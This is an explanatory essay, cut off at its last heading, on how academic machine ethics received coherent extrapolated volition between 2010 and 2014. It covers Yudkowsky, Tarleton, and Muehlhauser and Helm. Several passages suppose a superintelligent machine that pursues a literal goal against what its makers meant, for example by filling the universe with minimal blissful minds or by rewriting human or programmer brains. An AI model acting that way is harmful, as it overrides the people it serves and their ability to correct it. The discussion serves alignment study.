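# How academic machine ethics received coherent extrapolated volition, 2010 to 2014

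## Coherent extrapolated volition and machine ethics before 2010

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposed goal for a superintelligent machine, one that would far outdo the best human minds in nearly every field. The machine would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, had more time to think and were more like the people they wish they were, and it would act only where those improved wishes agree. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed the idea in a long essay, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). The Singularity Institute, the research organisation he had co-founded, published the essay and in 2013 changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

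Machine ethics, the academic field that studies how to make machines themselves behave ethically, developed in the 2000s around care robots, medical advice programs and software agents. These were much more modest machines than the superintelligent AI for which coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) was proposed. CEV entered the field's literature between 2010 and 2014.

### The 2004 proposal

Yudkowsky used the name Friendly AI for an AI with beneficial goals, and for the study of how to build one. He saw three problems for programmers: keeping a machine's goals stable while it rewrites its own code, choosing something good for it to do, and designing a framework for those goals that does not wipe out the human species. He thought the last was the hardest. In his example, an AI trained to make humans smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. CEV addresses only the second problem,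 the choice of goal. The essay does not explain how to build such a machine, as Yudkowsky warned his readers.

Yudkowsky began by distinguishing a decision from a volition. Fred wants a diamond and chooses box A because he believes the diamond is there, but it is in box B. In Yudkowsky's usage, Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B, because he would have chosen B had he known where the diamond was. Extrapolation means working out what a person would want under such improved conditions, and in this case it takes a single step. If Fred were instead a hunter-gatherer who had never heard of computers, and the question were what a superintelligence's code should look like, the extrapolation would cover years of imagined education, and today's Fred might not recognise the person he would become.

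Yudkowsky defined coherent extrapolated volition "in poetic terms" as what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we wish to be, and "had grown up farther together". He then explained the definition clause by clause.

Knowing more covers cases like the diamond. Thinking faster, which Yudkowsky extended to include thinking better, covers cases like that of a man who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks but would see a simpler way after another week's thought. The clause about the people we wish to be covers desires that a person would disown. For example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. In fact, Fred simply hates Steve, believes that hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified at his plan if he had less hatred in him. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition.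 He included growing up together because people form their views in company, and extrapolating each person in isolation would miss the social pressures that make people kinder.

The rest of the definition concerns agreement and self-correction. The machine acts where the extrapolation "converges rather than diverges" and where wishes "cohere rather than interfere". The essay treats these as different conditions, since coherence concerns agreement between persons and convergence concerns the course of humanity as a whole. Where that course depends on decisions people have not yet made, the machine should leave the options open. Later summaries treat the two as one condition. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, for example, refers to the desires "which converge", and "convergence" became the usual word for agreement between people's extrapolated wishes. (LessWrong is a discussion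 site that Yudkowsky founded.) The machine should also extrapolate "as we wish that extrapolated". Fred gets a say in which of his desires count, and the procedure may rewrite or replace itself if that is what people would want.

#### Spread, muddle and distance

An extrapolation can go wrong in several ways, and Yudkowsky proposed three measures for them, which he called ad hoc.

Spread is unpredictability in a person's volition. A volition shows spread if, for example, there is a 30 per cent chance that the person will want a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can compute. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when the person would refuse the banana if he got it and complain if he didn't. Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as he now is. At short distance, he would agree as soon as he heard the explanation. At medium distance, he would need long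 education and argument before the answer looked obvious. At long distance, he would find the result incomprehensible.

Yudkowsky uses these measures in his account of aggregation, the rule that combines many people's wishes into one decision. Coherence is strong agreement among many extrapolated volitions that have little spread or muddle and meet no strong opposition. A weak, muddled preference of 60 per cent of humanity might therefore lose to a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent. The rule is also cautious: the machine needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about, and distance weakens a "do this" faster than it weakens a "don't". In his example, there is an 80 per cent chance that our remote future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could follow. That is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably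 a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

When spread and muddle grow too large, a young Friendly AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down rather than guess. Yudkowsky considered "Humanity does not want anything coherent" a possible answer.

#### The initial dynamic

CEV is an initial dynamic, the process a machine runs first to find out what to do. Once it has worked out what humanity would want, the machine might replace CEV with a different AI, a constitution, a legislature or no AI at all. The programmers therefore do not have to get everything right, only to build a first version good enough to determine what should replace it.

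Yudkowsky used this point against the liberal alternative, a machine that grants each person their own extrapolated wish. A collective process can decide to hand power to individuals, but a process that serves individuals separately cannot rewrite the rules by which they affect one another, so any mistake in those rules would be permanent. He also argued that a strictly individual process might turn babies into something other than adult humans, because a six-month-old's mind contains no wish to become one.

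The extrapolation base, the set of beings whose wishes count at the start, was to be the humans alive at the time. The extrapolated majority would decide in the next round whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees.

#### His arguments for it, and the weak points he admitted

Yudkowsky's main argument was that designers who write a list of moral principles into a machine have no remedy if the list is wrong, and he complained that nobody else's proposal even allowed for that possibility. He represented human motivation as a utility function U(x), a measure of how good an outcome x is, equal to the sum of hundreds of drives, U₁(x), U₂(x) and so on. Ten commandments would at best give the machine rough copies, V₁(x) to V₁₀(x), of the first ten. The machine would then pursue those copies with complete disregard for U₁₁(x) up to, say, U₂₄₅(x), and might for instance keep people from harm at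 the cost of their liberty. He conceded that human minds do not really run on utility functions, but the argument requires only that people care about more things than any list contains.

Yudkowsky's second argument was about fairness. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were competent, sincere and afraid of their own mistakes, and who asked what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew who was writing a superintelligence. "Follow the Qur'an" would be useless, since he would ignore it. They would need advice that he could also give to them. Yudkowsky thought they would tell him to distrust his present self, to extrapolate a wiser one, and to include the whole world among the people whose volition was extrapolated, since they could not persuade him to include only Muslims. He therefore proposed to do the same himself. He said he did not know whether two projects this cautious would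 still have anything to fight over.

Yudkowsky gave thin reasons for expecting coherence. He argued that some disagreements rest on factual mistakes or poor thinking, which extrapolation would remove. He also argued that hatreds between peoples point in opposite directions and cancel, while the good will of a Gandhi or a Martin Luther King adds up, but he supported this only with an analogy to the photons in a laser. He called his own support for the belief that most people wish to be better than they are "worthless reasoning".

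Yudkowsky also considered the case in which 80 per cent of extrapolated humanity is selfish and votes to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent, or to permit the torture of artificial minds. He called this "a real possibility" but refused to write a bill of rights to prevent it, because he thought that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. A reader named Christian Rovner questioned him about this at length and was still uncomfortable at the end. The only protection Yudkowsky offered was an off switch, perhaps controlled by a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no. That protection would depend on who was chosen as judge, and the judge might be horrified by real moral progress, as a visitor from 1800 would be by much of the modern world.

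#### "Already obsolete"

Two days after finishing the essay, Yudkowsky decided that he had confused CEV as the initial dynamic, the first process the machine runs, with CEV as a "Nice Place to Live", a permanent arrangement for human life. He left the text standing and inserted a passage declaring it obsolete. The change most affected the rules on coherence and influence. Requiring broad compromise might make the initial dynamic too hard to change, so he demoted those rules to optional features of a later world and suggested that a strong enough win should allow the process to be rewritten outright. He added that he might scrap CEV entirely in 2005.

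The LessWrong Wiki states that Yudkowsky "considered CEV obsolete almost immediately". This is a little too strong, because the correction kept the definition and the idea of an initial dynamic. But the correction left the essay without a settled rule of aggregation.

### Machine ethics around 2009

The academic field was young and had no agreed name. In *Moral machines*, Wallach and Allen (2009) listed machine morality, machine ethics, roboethics and artificial morality as names for it. They wrote about artificial moral agents, machines that make moral decisions, and called for "functional morality", in which a machine monitors its behavior in light of the harm it may do or the duties it may neglect, whether or not it is conscious. *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, in Philosophy Now, described work to that date as "philosophical reflections peppered with a few experiments".

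The main distinction in machine ethics is between top-down approaches, in which designers program a stated moral theory into the machine, and bottom-up approaches, in which the machine learns morality from cases or experience. Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach were already using this distinction in *Artificial morality* (2005), with hybrids as a further option. Allen, a philosopher of mind, recalled in an interview for the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010) that the top-down label grew out of his earlier question of whether a machine could compute the theories of Kant or Bentham.

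Bentham's utilitarianism supplies the plainest top-down example. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, turned it into an algorithm. For every action open to the machine, and for every person whom the action affects, the program takes the intensity of the pleasure or displeasure (on a scale from 2 to −2), its duration and its probability, and computes

total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability).

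The right action is the one with the highest total. The Andersons did not think this was the best ethical theory, because it can allow one person's rights to be sacrificed for the general good, but it showed that a machine could follow a theory.

The philosopher Marcello Guarini took a bottom-up approach. He trained a small neural network on cases of killing and letting die, each labeled with a verdict. The network then produced plausible verdicts on new cases but could not produce reasons for them. Guarini concluded that an agent also needs principles to revise what it first learned.

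The Andersons' best-known program, MedEthEx, combined the approaches. It dealt with cases in which a patient refuses a treatment and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The designers fixed three duties in advance: to respect the patient's autonomy, to avoid harm and to do good. They scored each action from +2 to −2 on each duty, which produced 18 possible cases. The program derived a rule from four of these cases, using the answers that the Andersons took to be the consensus of medical ethicists. The rule was that the health worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would involve either some harm or a severe loss of benefit. This gave the right answer in the remaining 14 cases. A later program, EthEl, used the rule to decide when to remind an elderly patient to take medicine and when to call a doctor.

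In *Moral Machines*, Wallach and Allen doubted that top-down theories could work by themselves, and called them "computationally unworkable for real-time decisions". The philosopher Peter Danielson, reviewing the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, answered that two computer scientists, Pereira and Saptawijaya, had already programmed one principle, the doctrine of double effect, to handle trolley problems, dilemmas in which saving several people means killing one. Danielson also thought that special-purpose robots needed a narrower morality than the human one. He compared them to dogs, which can follow some rules under some temptations while their owners stay responsible, and expected that model to be more useful for the foreseeable future.

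All of this early machine ethics work depended on limits that a superintelligence would remove. MedEthEx dealt with one dilemma and two possible actions, and its designers could take the answers of a panel of experts as correct. Yudkowsky wanted a procedure that would be safe even if the experts were wrong.

### Ideal preferences and reflective equilibrium

Moral philosophers had long discussed something close to an individual's extrapolated volition. According to ideal preference theories, also called full-information theories, what is good for someone is what they would want if they were fully informed and rational. In one form of the theory, a person's good is what an ideal adviser, an imagined and fully informed version of that person, would want for the actual, ignorant one. This can differ from what the adviser would want for itself, because the two may be in different situations. For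 example, an adviser who knows everything has no use for a library card but may well want the actual person to have one. Philosophers have raised serious objections to such advisers, and these became objections to CEV.

The 2004 essay does not mention this literature. The resemblance is clearest in a later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, which separates the theory of what "right" means from the goal for a machine. According to the theory, asking what is right means asking what an idealised version of oneself would want with all the facts, all the arguments and perfect self-knowledge. The 2004 essay comes close to this when Yudkowsky describes his own moral thinking and calls the answer he would give if he knew more and thought faster the right one. However, he wrote that humanity's combined volition "has no moral authority", and that he would have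 no obligation to change his mind if he disagreed with it. Unlike an ideal preference theory, which is an account of one person's good, CEV is an instruction to a machine about everyone, so it also needs a rule for combining people's preferences.

Reflective equilibrium is John Rawls's term for the state in which a person's principles and particular judgements fit together. To reach it, a person tests a principle against cases, giving up the principle where its verdict is intolerable or the judgement where the principle seems more secure, until neither needs to change. The Andersons took their method from this process, drawing a principle from clear cases and refining it on further ones. CEV would require the machine to predict where such a process would end for billions of people, in conditions that none of them has experienced.

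### From the mailing list to a conference in Tokyo

Enthusiasts were the first to discuss CEV, in a setting far removed from peer review. In the essay, Yudkowsky answers questions from named readers, several of whom had pages on the wiki of SL4, a mailing list about advanced technology and the future. He did not want them to discuss the most tempting topic, what CEV would decide or what kind of world it would create. Anyone who wished to argue about this on the list first had to donate to the Singularity Institute: $10 for 48 hours, $50 for a month, $200 for a year, or $1,000 for a pass until the Singularity. Pointing out problems and discussing technical matters were free.

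In 2009 three visiting fellows of the institute, Carl Shulman, Henrik Jonsson and Nick Tarleton, took its concerns to academic philosophers. They contributed two three-page papers to the Fifth Asia-Pacific Computing and Philosophy Conference, held at the University of Tokyo on 1 and 2 October.

In *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence* (2009), Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton argued that machine ethics rested on assumptions that held for near-term robots but would fail for superintelligent agents. They borrowed the computer scientist Gary Drescher's distinction between situation-action machines and choice machines. A situation-action machine has rules that link stimuli to responses, and its goals are only implicit in those rules. A choice machine has a utility function over outcomes and picks the action it expects to score best. Rules can work well enough while the machine's surroundings stay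 fixed. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton identified four conditions that might not stay fixed and the task that arises when each one changes.

| What machine ethics assumed | What a designer must do if it fails |
|---|---|
| Humans design the agent, and it cannot alter its own architecture | Give it goals that it would not wish to rewrite |
| Humans are more powerful, so incentives can secure cooperation | Make it want the same outcomes as humanity for their own sake |
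| Designers can test it in surroundings much like those of its eventual use | Find motives that stay benign as its knowledge and abilities change |
| Development goes in small steps under human supervision | Have the goals right before a possible "intelligence explosion", in which machines rapidly design ever better successors |

Shulman and colleagues concluded from this that designers would need something close to a choice machine, "with values that fully reflect those of humanity". They added that people cannot simply write those values down, because they have no introspective access to the causes of their own moral intuitions. They argued that even a small chance of superintelligence would justify starting the work early, because the consequences would be so large and the warning might be short. In three pages they could do little more than cite others for the premise that an intelligence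 explosion is possible. A reader who rejected that premise had no reason to abandon the field's step-by-step methods.

The other paper, *Which consequentialism?* (Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton, 2009), criticized the top-down approach by examining the moral theory that looks easiest to program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines consequentialism as the view that the rightness of an act depends only on consequences, either of the act itself or of something related to it, such as its motive or a general rule. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton argued that it is a family of theories with many "free variables", settings on which philosophers' intuitions conflict. The summary in LessWrong's *Moral divergence* lists several. Hedonists disagree about how much each pleasure or pain is worth. Those who want to satisfy preferences disagree about what a preference is, and about whether its actual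 satisfaction matters or only the experience of satisfaction. Everyone who compares people's welfare must also choose between summing and averaging it. Two machines that differed only in this last choice could pursue opposite policies, since adding people whose lives are barely worth living raises total welfare and may lower the average.

Human consequentialists of different schools behave much alike, but Shulman and colleagues thought this a misleading guide to how much the settings would matter in a machine. They relied on psychological evidence that people's moral decisions come largely from unconscious intuitions, and that the theories people profess are mostly rationalisations after the fact. When a philosopher's theory recommends something monstrous, the intuitions he shares with other humans hold him back, but a machine with only the explicit theory has no such restraint. Yudkowsky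 had made nearly the same complaint in 2004 about ten commandments, which he thought made sense only to a listener who was already human.

Bottom-up learning also drew criticism, because a machine may generalise wrongly from its examples and acquire the wrong values. Shulman and colleagues recommended that machine ethics draw on moral psychology, and according to LessWrong they also looked to neuroscience and experimental philosophy. Their advice covers where to look for human values but leaves open what a machine should do when the evidence shows those values to be confused or in conflict, which is the question CEV was meant to answer.

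*Machine Ethics and Superintelligence* does not use the name CEV. The only work by Yudkowsky it cites is a 2008 chapter on AI and global risk in an Oxford University Press volume. The abstract of *Which consequentialism?* does not mention CEV either. Tarleton used the name in the title of his own paper the following year.

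## Nick Tarleton's 2010 paper on a meta-level approach

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition: A Meta-Level Approach to Machine Ethics* (2010), Tarleton presented CEV to readers in machine ethics. His abstract describes goals for artificial agents without using Yudkowsky's term "Friendly AI."

Tarleton argued that machine ethics matters for many kinds of artificial agent, but becomes especially difficult and important once agents have at least human-level intelligence. Designers must give such an agent goals. They could program in a particular moral theory, but Tarleton thought this would run into "numerous philosophical and immediate ethical difficulties". He concluded that they should instead build a system that discovers which goals people would, on reflection, want such agents to have, a solution he credited to Yudkowsky.

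Tarleton, Shulman and Jonsson had described some of the philosophical difficulties a year earlier, arguing that even a simple-looking theory has settings on which philosophers disagree. The ethical difficulties probably concern who gets to decide. A small team that programs its favourite theory into a very powerful machine has chosen for everyone else, including those who think the theory is wrong. A commenter on *Coherent extrapolated dreaming*, a later LessWrong post, likewise argued that writing down the correct goals directly would, if it succeeded, be a way of "taking over the world" with one's own values, and that it is too easy to fool oneself about them.

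These difficulties don't by themselves show that a system for discovering goals would do better. Its designers would still have to decide what counts as reflection and whose reflection counts, and philosophers disagree about those questions too. The argument works only if mistakes in those decisions are rarer or easier to correct than mistakes in a moral theory.

CEV requires a machine to predict what all of humanity would want after long reflection. Tarleton's concern begins at human-level intelligence, but a machine at that level would be about as bad at this as a person. In his later account on Arbital, Yudkowsky calls CEV "rather complicated and meta" and advises against trying it with the first AI anyone builds. He says the first should probably be a more limited machine that carries out particular tasks, and CEV might then be a target for the second.

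### What "meta-level" means

An object-level goal describes what a machine should bring about. A meta-level goal describes how it should find that out.

Suppose designers tell a machine to maximise total welfare. It calculates that an enormous population with lives barely worth living would have more total welfare than today's population living well, so it starts to create one. When people protest, the machine counts their distress as a loss of welfare but continues because the gain is larger. Its goal gives it no reason to treat the protest as evidence that maximising total welfare might be wrong.

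Suppose the designers instead give the machine the task of finding out what people would endorse. This meta-level approach doesn't rule out any moral theory in advance, so the machine can consider total utilitarianism too, but only as one possible answer. It would predict how people would judge the theory once they had understood the arguments and seen what the enormous population would be like. If nearly everyone would reject the result, the machine would not produce it. If people would accept the theory within limits, the machine would adopt those limits as well. If full reflection would turn everyone into total utilitarians, it would do exactly what the utilitarian machine does.

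The machine could also set aside moral convictions that people hold sincerely. *Normative extrapolated volition*, a later LessWrong page, gives the example of someone who wants to outlaw green shoes and believes the motive is pure goodness of heart. A machine that learned only from people's stated views would learn to ban the shoes. But if this person could see a printout of all the emotions at work, they would find a good deal of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and would drop the idea.

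An instruction to do what people would endorse on reflection may sound too vague to program. Yudkowsky discussed this problem in a comment on a LessWrong post by Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author writing as crazy88. MIRI put a cleaned-up version of the post on its website in 2013. Yudkowsky imagined a philosophy student who tells a chess programmer to make the program play "good moves", explaining that these are wise, well informed and unlikely to look bad later. The programmer can't use this advice, and needs a test that a computer can apply to a position to tell whether it is a win. With that test and unlimited computing power, a program could play perfect chess by searching through all the continuations. With ordinary computing power, it could at least approximate perfect play, because perfect play is now clearly defined.

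Yudkowsky wanted the same kind of definition for a beneficial machine, and he sketched how it might work for one person. The machine observes the person and builds a model that predicts their decisions. If the person mistakes a glass of bleach for water, an accurate model predicts that they will drink it. The machine then separates the person's values from their beliefs, replaces the beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and runs the model again. The model now predicts that the person would choose water instead of the bleach.

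The difficult step is separating values from beliefs. Yudkowsky conceded that an accurate model of human decisions would be "a highly messy structure" and that getting coherent advice out of it "isn't a trivial problem". Anyone can tell the value from the false belief in the bleach case. It is much harder when someone's love of their country consists partly of beliefs about its history, because correcting those beliefs may leave no clear value behind.

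*Coherent extrapolated dreaming* makes the more general complaint that AI designers who get stuck on what goodness is are tempted to add another layer of indirection. The commenter who worried about taking over the world agreed, and admitted that his own research amounted to adding infinitely many layers. The complaint is fair wherever the new layer is as vague as the question it replaces. It is less fair to the bleach example, where the layer lets the machine get from what the person would do to what the person wants without anyone having to say what is good.

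### Top-down, bottom-up or neither

Tarleton compared CEV with other proposed methods for creating artificial moral agents, citing "Wallach & Collin 2007" for those methods. The citation seems to be a mistake for a paper on machine morality by Wendell Wallach, Colin Allen and Iva Smit, published in AI & Society in 2008. They classified such methods as top-down or bottom-up, and CEV does not fit neatly into either category.

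CEV resembles a bottom-up method in that the machine gets its values from people, without being told in advance whether liberty matters more than comfort. But a bottom-up learner such as Guarini's network treats the verdicts in its training cases as correct and generalizes from them to new cases. A machine running CEV would treat people's present verdicts as evidence, some of it misleading, about what they would think under better conditions.

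Those conditions are top-down, since the designers choose them before the machine starts. The designers make ethical judgements when they decide that more knowledge improves a person's wishes, that people should be treated as the people they wish they were, and that the extrapolation base should include all living humans. Ideal preference theories rest on similar judgements, and *Normative extrapolated volition* openly presents extrapolated volition as a moral theory.

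Muehlhauser and crazy88 answered this by arguing that ideal adviser theories have to give a plausible answer in every case because they are accounts of what value is. Extrapolating one person's volition, they argued, is only a technique that helps a machine find out, "to some reasonable but not necessarily perfect level of accuracy", what is of value to that person. This lowers the standard the technique has to meet, since a thermometer can be useful without being a theory of heat. But the technique still has to measure the right thing, and someone who believes that God's commands settle what is good, whatever anyone would want, has no reason to think that extrapolating volition does so.

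CEV is best described as a hybrid, a type that Allen, Smit and Wallach had already allowed for in 2005. Its closest earlier relative is MedEthEx, whose designers fixed the duties and left the program to work out how to balance them. CEV's designers instead fix the conditions of reflection, and the machine works out the values. Yudkowsky's clause "as we wish that extrapolated" lets people revise those conditions, which MedEthEx did not allow. But the people revising them are themselves extrapolated, at least at first, under the designers' original conditions, so the designers' choices always have some influence on the result.

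That makes CEV hard to defend as neutral between moral theories. It is easier to defend as a compromise. A religious believer may think that CEV measures the wrong thing and still prefer it to a machine that enforces utilitarianism, because the believer's convictions at least go into the extrapolation. A utilitarian may likewise prefer it to a machine that enforces scripture. Arbital describes CEV in much this way, as a shared target that everyone inside a project might find acceptable.

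### Volition extrapolated once

Muehlhauser and crazy88 quote Tarleton as saying the intent of CEV is that "our volition be extrapolated once and acted on". He adds that the first extrapolation could produce an "object-level goal system" that people would be willing to give to a superintelligent machine.

On this reading, the meta-level stage is temporary. A machine works out what people would want a superintelligence to aim at, and a superintelligence then pursues those aims without continually consulting a model of humanity. Muehlhauser and crazy88 describe an initial AI that determines what sort of superintelligence to create.

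This fits Yudkowsky's idea of CEV as an initial dynamic, but it is narrower than his list of possible outcomes, which included a legislature and no AI at all. Tarleton wrote only that the extrapolation "could" generate a goal system, so he may have meant it as one outcome among several.

A commenter on the same post, who signed as Shmi, thought the word "once" was important because it "breaks the loop". Shmi had studied solutions of Einstein's equations that permit time travel, and had come to distrust any argument that circles back on itself. A single extrapolation would avoid a real loop, though another reader doubted that talk of loops explained anything. If a machine extrapolates people's wishes, acts on them, and then extrapolates again from the people its actions have changed, its own influence becomes part of the evidence about what it should do. For example, it might make people easier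 to please and then correctly report that they were pleased.

The drawback is that everything depends on one run. If the machine misreads people then, the mistake goes into the goals of a superintelligence, and people who notice it later may be unable to correct it. A good extrapolation would account for this danger, since well-informed people would presumably ask for a goal system that their descendants could revise. But people would need that provision if the extrapolation were bad, and a bad extrapolation might leave it out. Yudkowsky's "Last Judge" therefore matters more on Tarleton's reading than it would if the machine kept consulting people.

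### Individual volition followed by negotiation

In a note, Muehlhauser and crazy88 credit Tarleton with a variant of CEV called "Individual Extrapolated Volition followed by Negotiation". The machine first extrapolates each person's preferences separately by correcting the person's factual mistakes and letting them reflect. The extrapolated people then negotiate a combined utility function, a single measure of how good each outcome is, which becomes the superintelligence's goal.

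In 2004 Yudkowsky wanted people to have "grown up farther together", but in the variant they meet to bargain only after they have finished reflecting. Yudkowsky's machine acts only where people's wishes cohere, whereas in the variant people who disagree can trade, each giving way on matters they care less about.

Trading requires fewer assumptions about human nature than coherence does. Gopal Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, argued that a machine can serve people's values without getting everyone to agree, as long as it finds an outcome that satisfies them all with the resources available. Two people who each want an apple may well come into conflict if there is only one, but not if there are two. Sarma concluded that any judgment of such a scheme depends on knowing how much the machine has to distribute. A superintelligence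 might have a great deal, but abundance would not help with wishes about how other people should live.

Tarleton's abstract refers to "underspecified and uncertain areas for further research" without naming them, but the negotiation has some obvious gaps. It needs a rule for what happens if the parties fail to agree, because someone who would be content with no agreement can hold out for more. The designers would also have to decide whether a negotiator may gain by threatening to make things worse for others. The reflection before the negotiation needs a stopping point too, since a person's views might keep changing for as long as the machine lets them reflect.

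### Publication and readers

Tarleton addressed his 2010 paper to academic machine ethics but published it as a report of the Singularity Institute in San Francisco, which had also published the original proposal. Bibliographic entries for the paper list no journal or conference, and there is no sign that outside reviewers assessed it. His two papers with Shulman and Jonsson had appeared in the proceedings of an academic conference.

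Even the institute's own staff did not always cite Tarleton's report. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a chapter in a Springer volume, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) recommended a version of the same approach. They cited both of the 2009 papers, and Yudkowsky's essay for CEV, but not Tarleton. The LessWrong Wiki's article on CEV does list the report as further reading, along with blog posts by Wei Dai and Vladimir Slepnev.

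Sarma, who was at Emory University, cited the report beside Yudkowsky's essay as a source for CEV. He was not on the institute's staff, but he had contact with people close to it. He thanked Eric Drexler and Anders Sandberg for their comments, and Sandberg had written with Nick Bostrom for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Muehlhauser and crazy88 used the report most, taking both the "extrapolated once" reading and the negotiation variant from it. Neither they nor Sarma discussed Tarleton's comparison with the artificial moral agents of Wallach, Allen and Smit, the part most likely to interest people already working in machine ethics.

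## Muehlhauser and Helm's 2012 chapter on the Singularity and machine ethics

The chapter by Muehlhauser and Helm had a better chance than Tarleton's report of reaching academics, because it appeared in a Springer volume, Eden, Moor and colleagues' *Singularity Hypotheses*. The editors were a computer scientist and three philosophers at universities in Britain, the United States and the Netherlands, and Muehlhauser and Helm thanked anonymous reviewers for their comments. The printed chapter has the title "The Singularity and Machine Ethics", while the institute's own, nearly identical version is *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*. (The singularity is a supposed future event that would radically change human civilisation, in this case the arrival of superintelligent machines.)

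Muehlhauser and Helm took from earlier writers the premise that a self-improving AI could become too powerful for people to stop. People would have to give it the right goals before that happened, and most of the chapter is about why that is hard. They argued first from moral philosophy and then from cognitive science that nobody can yet specify what humans value. They concluded that machine ethics should turn to ideal preference theories, and they counted CEV as one of these. The same recommendation appears in the 2011 abstract of *The Singularity and Machine Ethics*, which the editors posted on the volume's blog.

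### The machine superoptimizer

Muehlhauser and Helm thought "intelligence" was a misleading word for the danger they had in mind, because people like intelligence. They cited research in which laypeople associated intelligence with being careful, correct and socially competent, and thought it unlikely to accompany dishonesty. They attributed this partly to the affect heuristic, the habit of judging a thing by the feelings it arouses, which leads someone who likes intelligence to expect a very intelligent being to have other good qualities too. AI researchers can make the same mistake. J. Storrs Hall had suggested that machines may turn out more moral than people, partly because criminality in humans is correlated with low IQ. Muehlhauser and Helm replied that any such link probably depends on human brains and human societies, from which we can infer little about a machine.

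Muehlhauser and Helm therefore wrote of a "machine superoptimizer". Optimization power is the ability to achieve goals in a wide variety of environments, whatever the goals are. A superoptimizer with the goal of maximising the number of paperclips would be extremely good at making paperclips. The definition doesn't require it to be conscious or honest, to decide that it had made enough, or to listen to a moral argument.

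Readers responded fairly well to the new word. One commenter on Muehlhauser's LessWrong post *Draft of Muehlhauser & Helm, 'The Singularity and Machine Ethics'* decided to stop using "superintelligence", though another thought the old word was fine. In a printed reply, the philosopher Jordi Vallverdú rejected everything the chapter said about ethics but found the label convenient.

But Muehlhauser and Helm explained in a footnote that "superoptimizer" meant a future machine with a utility function that assigns a value to states of the world, unlike the reinforcement learning agents of their day, which only maximise expected reward. Much of the chapter depends on that design. A machine that does not pursue one explicit goal as far as possible might have other faults, but they gave no reason to expect it to have the ones they described.

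### The Golem Genie

Moral philosophers' standard way of attacking one another's theories is to find cases where they give repugnant answers. Hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure is good and that people should produce as much of it as possible, implies that a person ought to spend life plugged into a machine that supplies pleasant experiences. A theory based on strict duties might forbid someone from stopping to save a car crash victim if that meant breaking a promise to meet a friend for lunch. More sophisticated theories have counterexamples too. Muehlhauser and Helm called this the "moral theory merry-go-round".

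To show why the choice of moral principles matters, Muehlhauser and Helm asked the reader to imagine an unstoppably powerful genie who promises to return in fifty years. The reader must then give it a consistent set of moral principles, which it will enforce throughout the universe until the end of time. If the reader has none ready, the genie will adopt the first logically coherent moral theory that anyone states to it, and nobody can change that theory afterwards.

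They named this figure the Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that does exactly as it is told. (Their example of a golem that polishes a dish until it is as thin as paper comes from a Terry Pratchett novel.) The Golem Genie has two dangerous properties, superpower and literalness. It can reshape reality, and will reach its goals by efficient methods no human would expect. It also recognises only precise specifications of rules and values, and lacks the common sense people use to fill in gaps.

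Some readers of Muehlhauser's draft thought the genie was forced, and it does disappear from the chapter soon after it appears. Its literalness also invites the objection that a machine clever enough to reshape the universe could surely work out what its designers meant. Yudkowsky replied in his own chapter for Eden and colleagues that programmers do not give an AI its code to look over and hand back if something seems wrong, because "The code *is* the AI". The machine may know that its makers wanted something else and have no goal that makes this matter. Literalness is easier to defend when understood this way, as a claim about the machine's goals. Yudkowsky thought programmers might be able to build a machine that does what they mean, but he called this a major technical challenge. If they defined doing what they mean as maximising their own satisfaction with the code, for example, the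 machine might rewrite their brains until they were satisfied.

### One theory put to the test

Muehlhauser and Helm proposed a "machine superoptimizer test", in which one imagines a superoptimizer with a moral theory as its goal and works out what it would do. They began with hedonistic utilitarianism, a version of which the Andersons' program had already applied. People would give such a program its list of actions, but a superoptimizer would draw up its own, which could include anything physically possible.

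A little arithmetic, which is not in the chapter, shows where this leads. Suppose the machine has resources R, that running one mind of a certain kind costs c, and that each such mind feels an amount of pleasure p. It can run R/c minds, so

total pleasure = (R / c) × p.

The machine should therefore choose the kind of mind with the highest p/c. Suppose a human life contains 10 units of pleasure and requires a million units of resources, while the smallest mind that can feel pleasure contains 1 unit and requires 1. The same resources then yield 100,000 times as much pleasure when used for the small minds. These figures are invented, but the machine would favor the small minds whenever they produce more pleasure per unit of resources than human lives do. In the chapter, the machine fills its part of the universe with tiny digital minds, each running a single maximally pleasant experience in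 a loop.

A designer might try to prevent this by counting only human pleasure and defining it precisely. Muehlhauser and Helm took a definition from neuroscientists, who had come to regard pleasure as a "gloss" that brain regions called hedonic hotspots add to a sensation. A machine that maximised this gloss in humans could use drugs or surgery to add it to everything they feel, or restructure their brains so that lying motionless on the ground felt as good as anything can. If the designer instead defined pleasure broadly, as any reward signal in a brain or a computer, the machine could go back to making trillions of tiny minds, each with its signal at its maximum.

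This is a good argument that more careful wording will not fix the theory, since each definition opens a new way to satisfy it. The last step is weaker. Muehlhauser and Helm inferred from people's dislike of these worlds that pleasure is not the only thing people value. A convinced hedonist can answer that the dislike is prejudice and that a universe of tiny blissful minds would be the best one possible. Muehlhauser and Helm did not claim to have refuted this hedonist. They called their cases "intuition pumps", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for thought experiments that draw out an intuition, and admitted that cognitive science might offer stronger evidence.

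### Suffering, desires and rules

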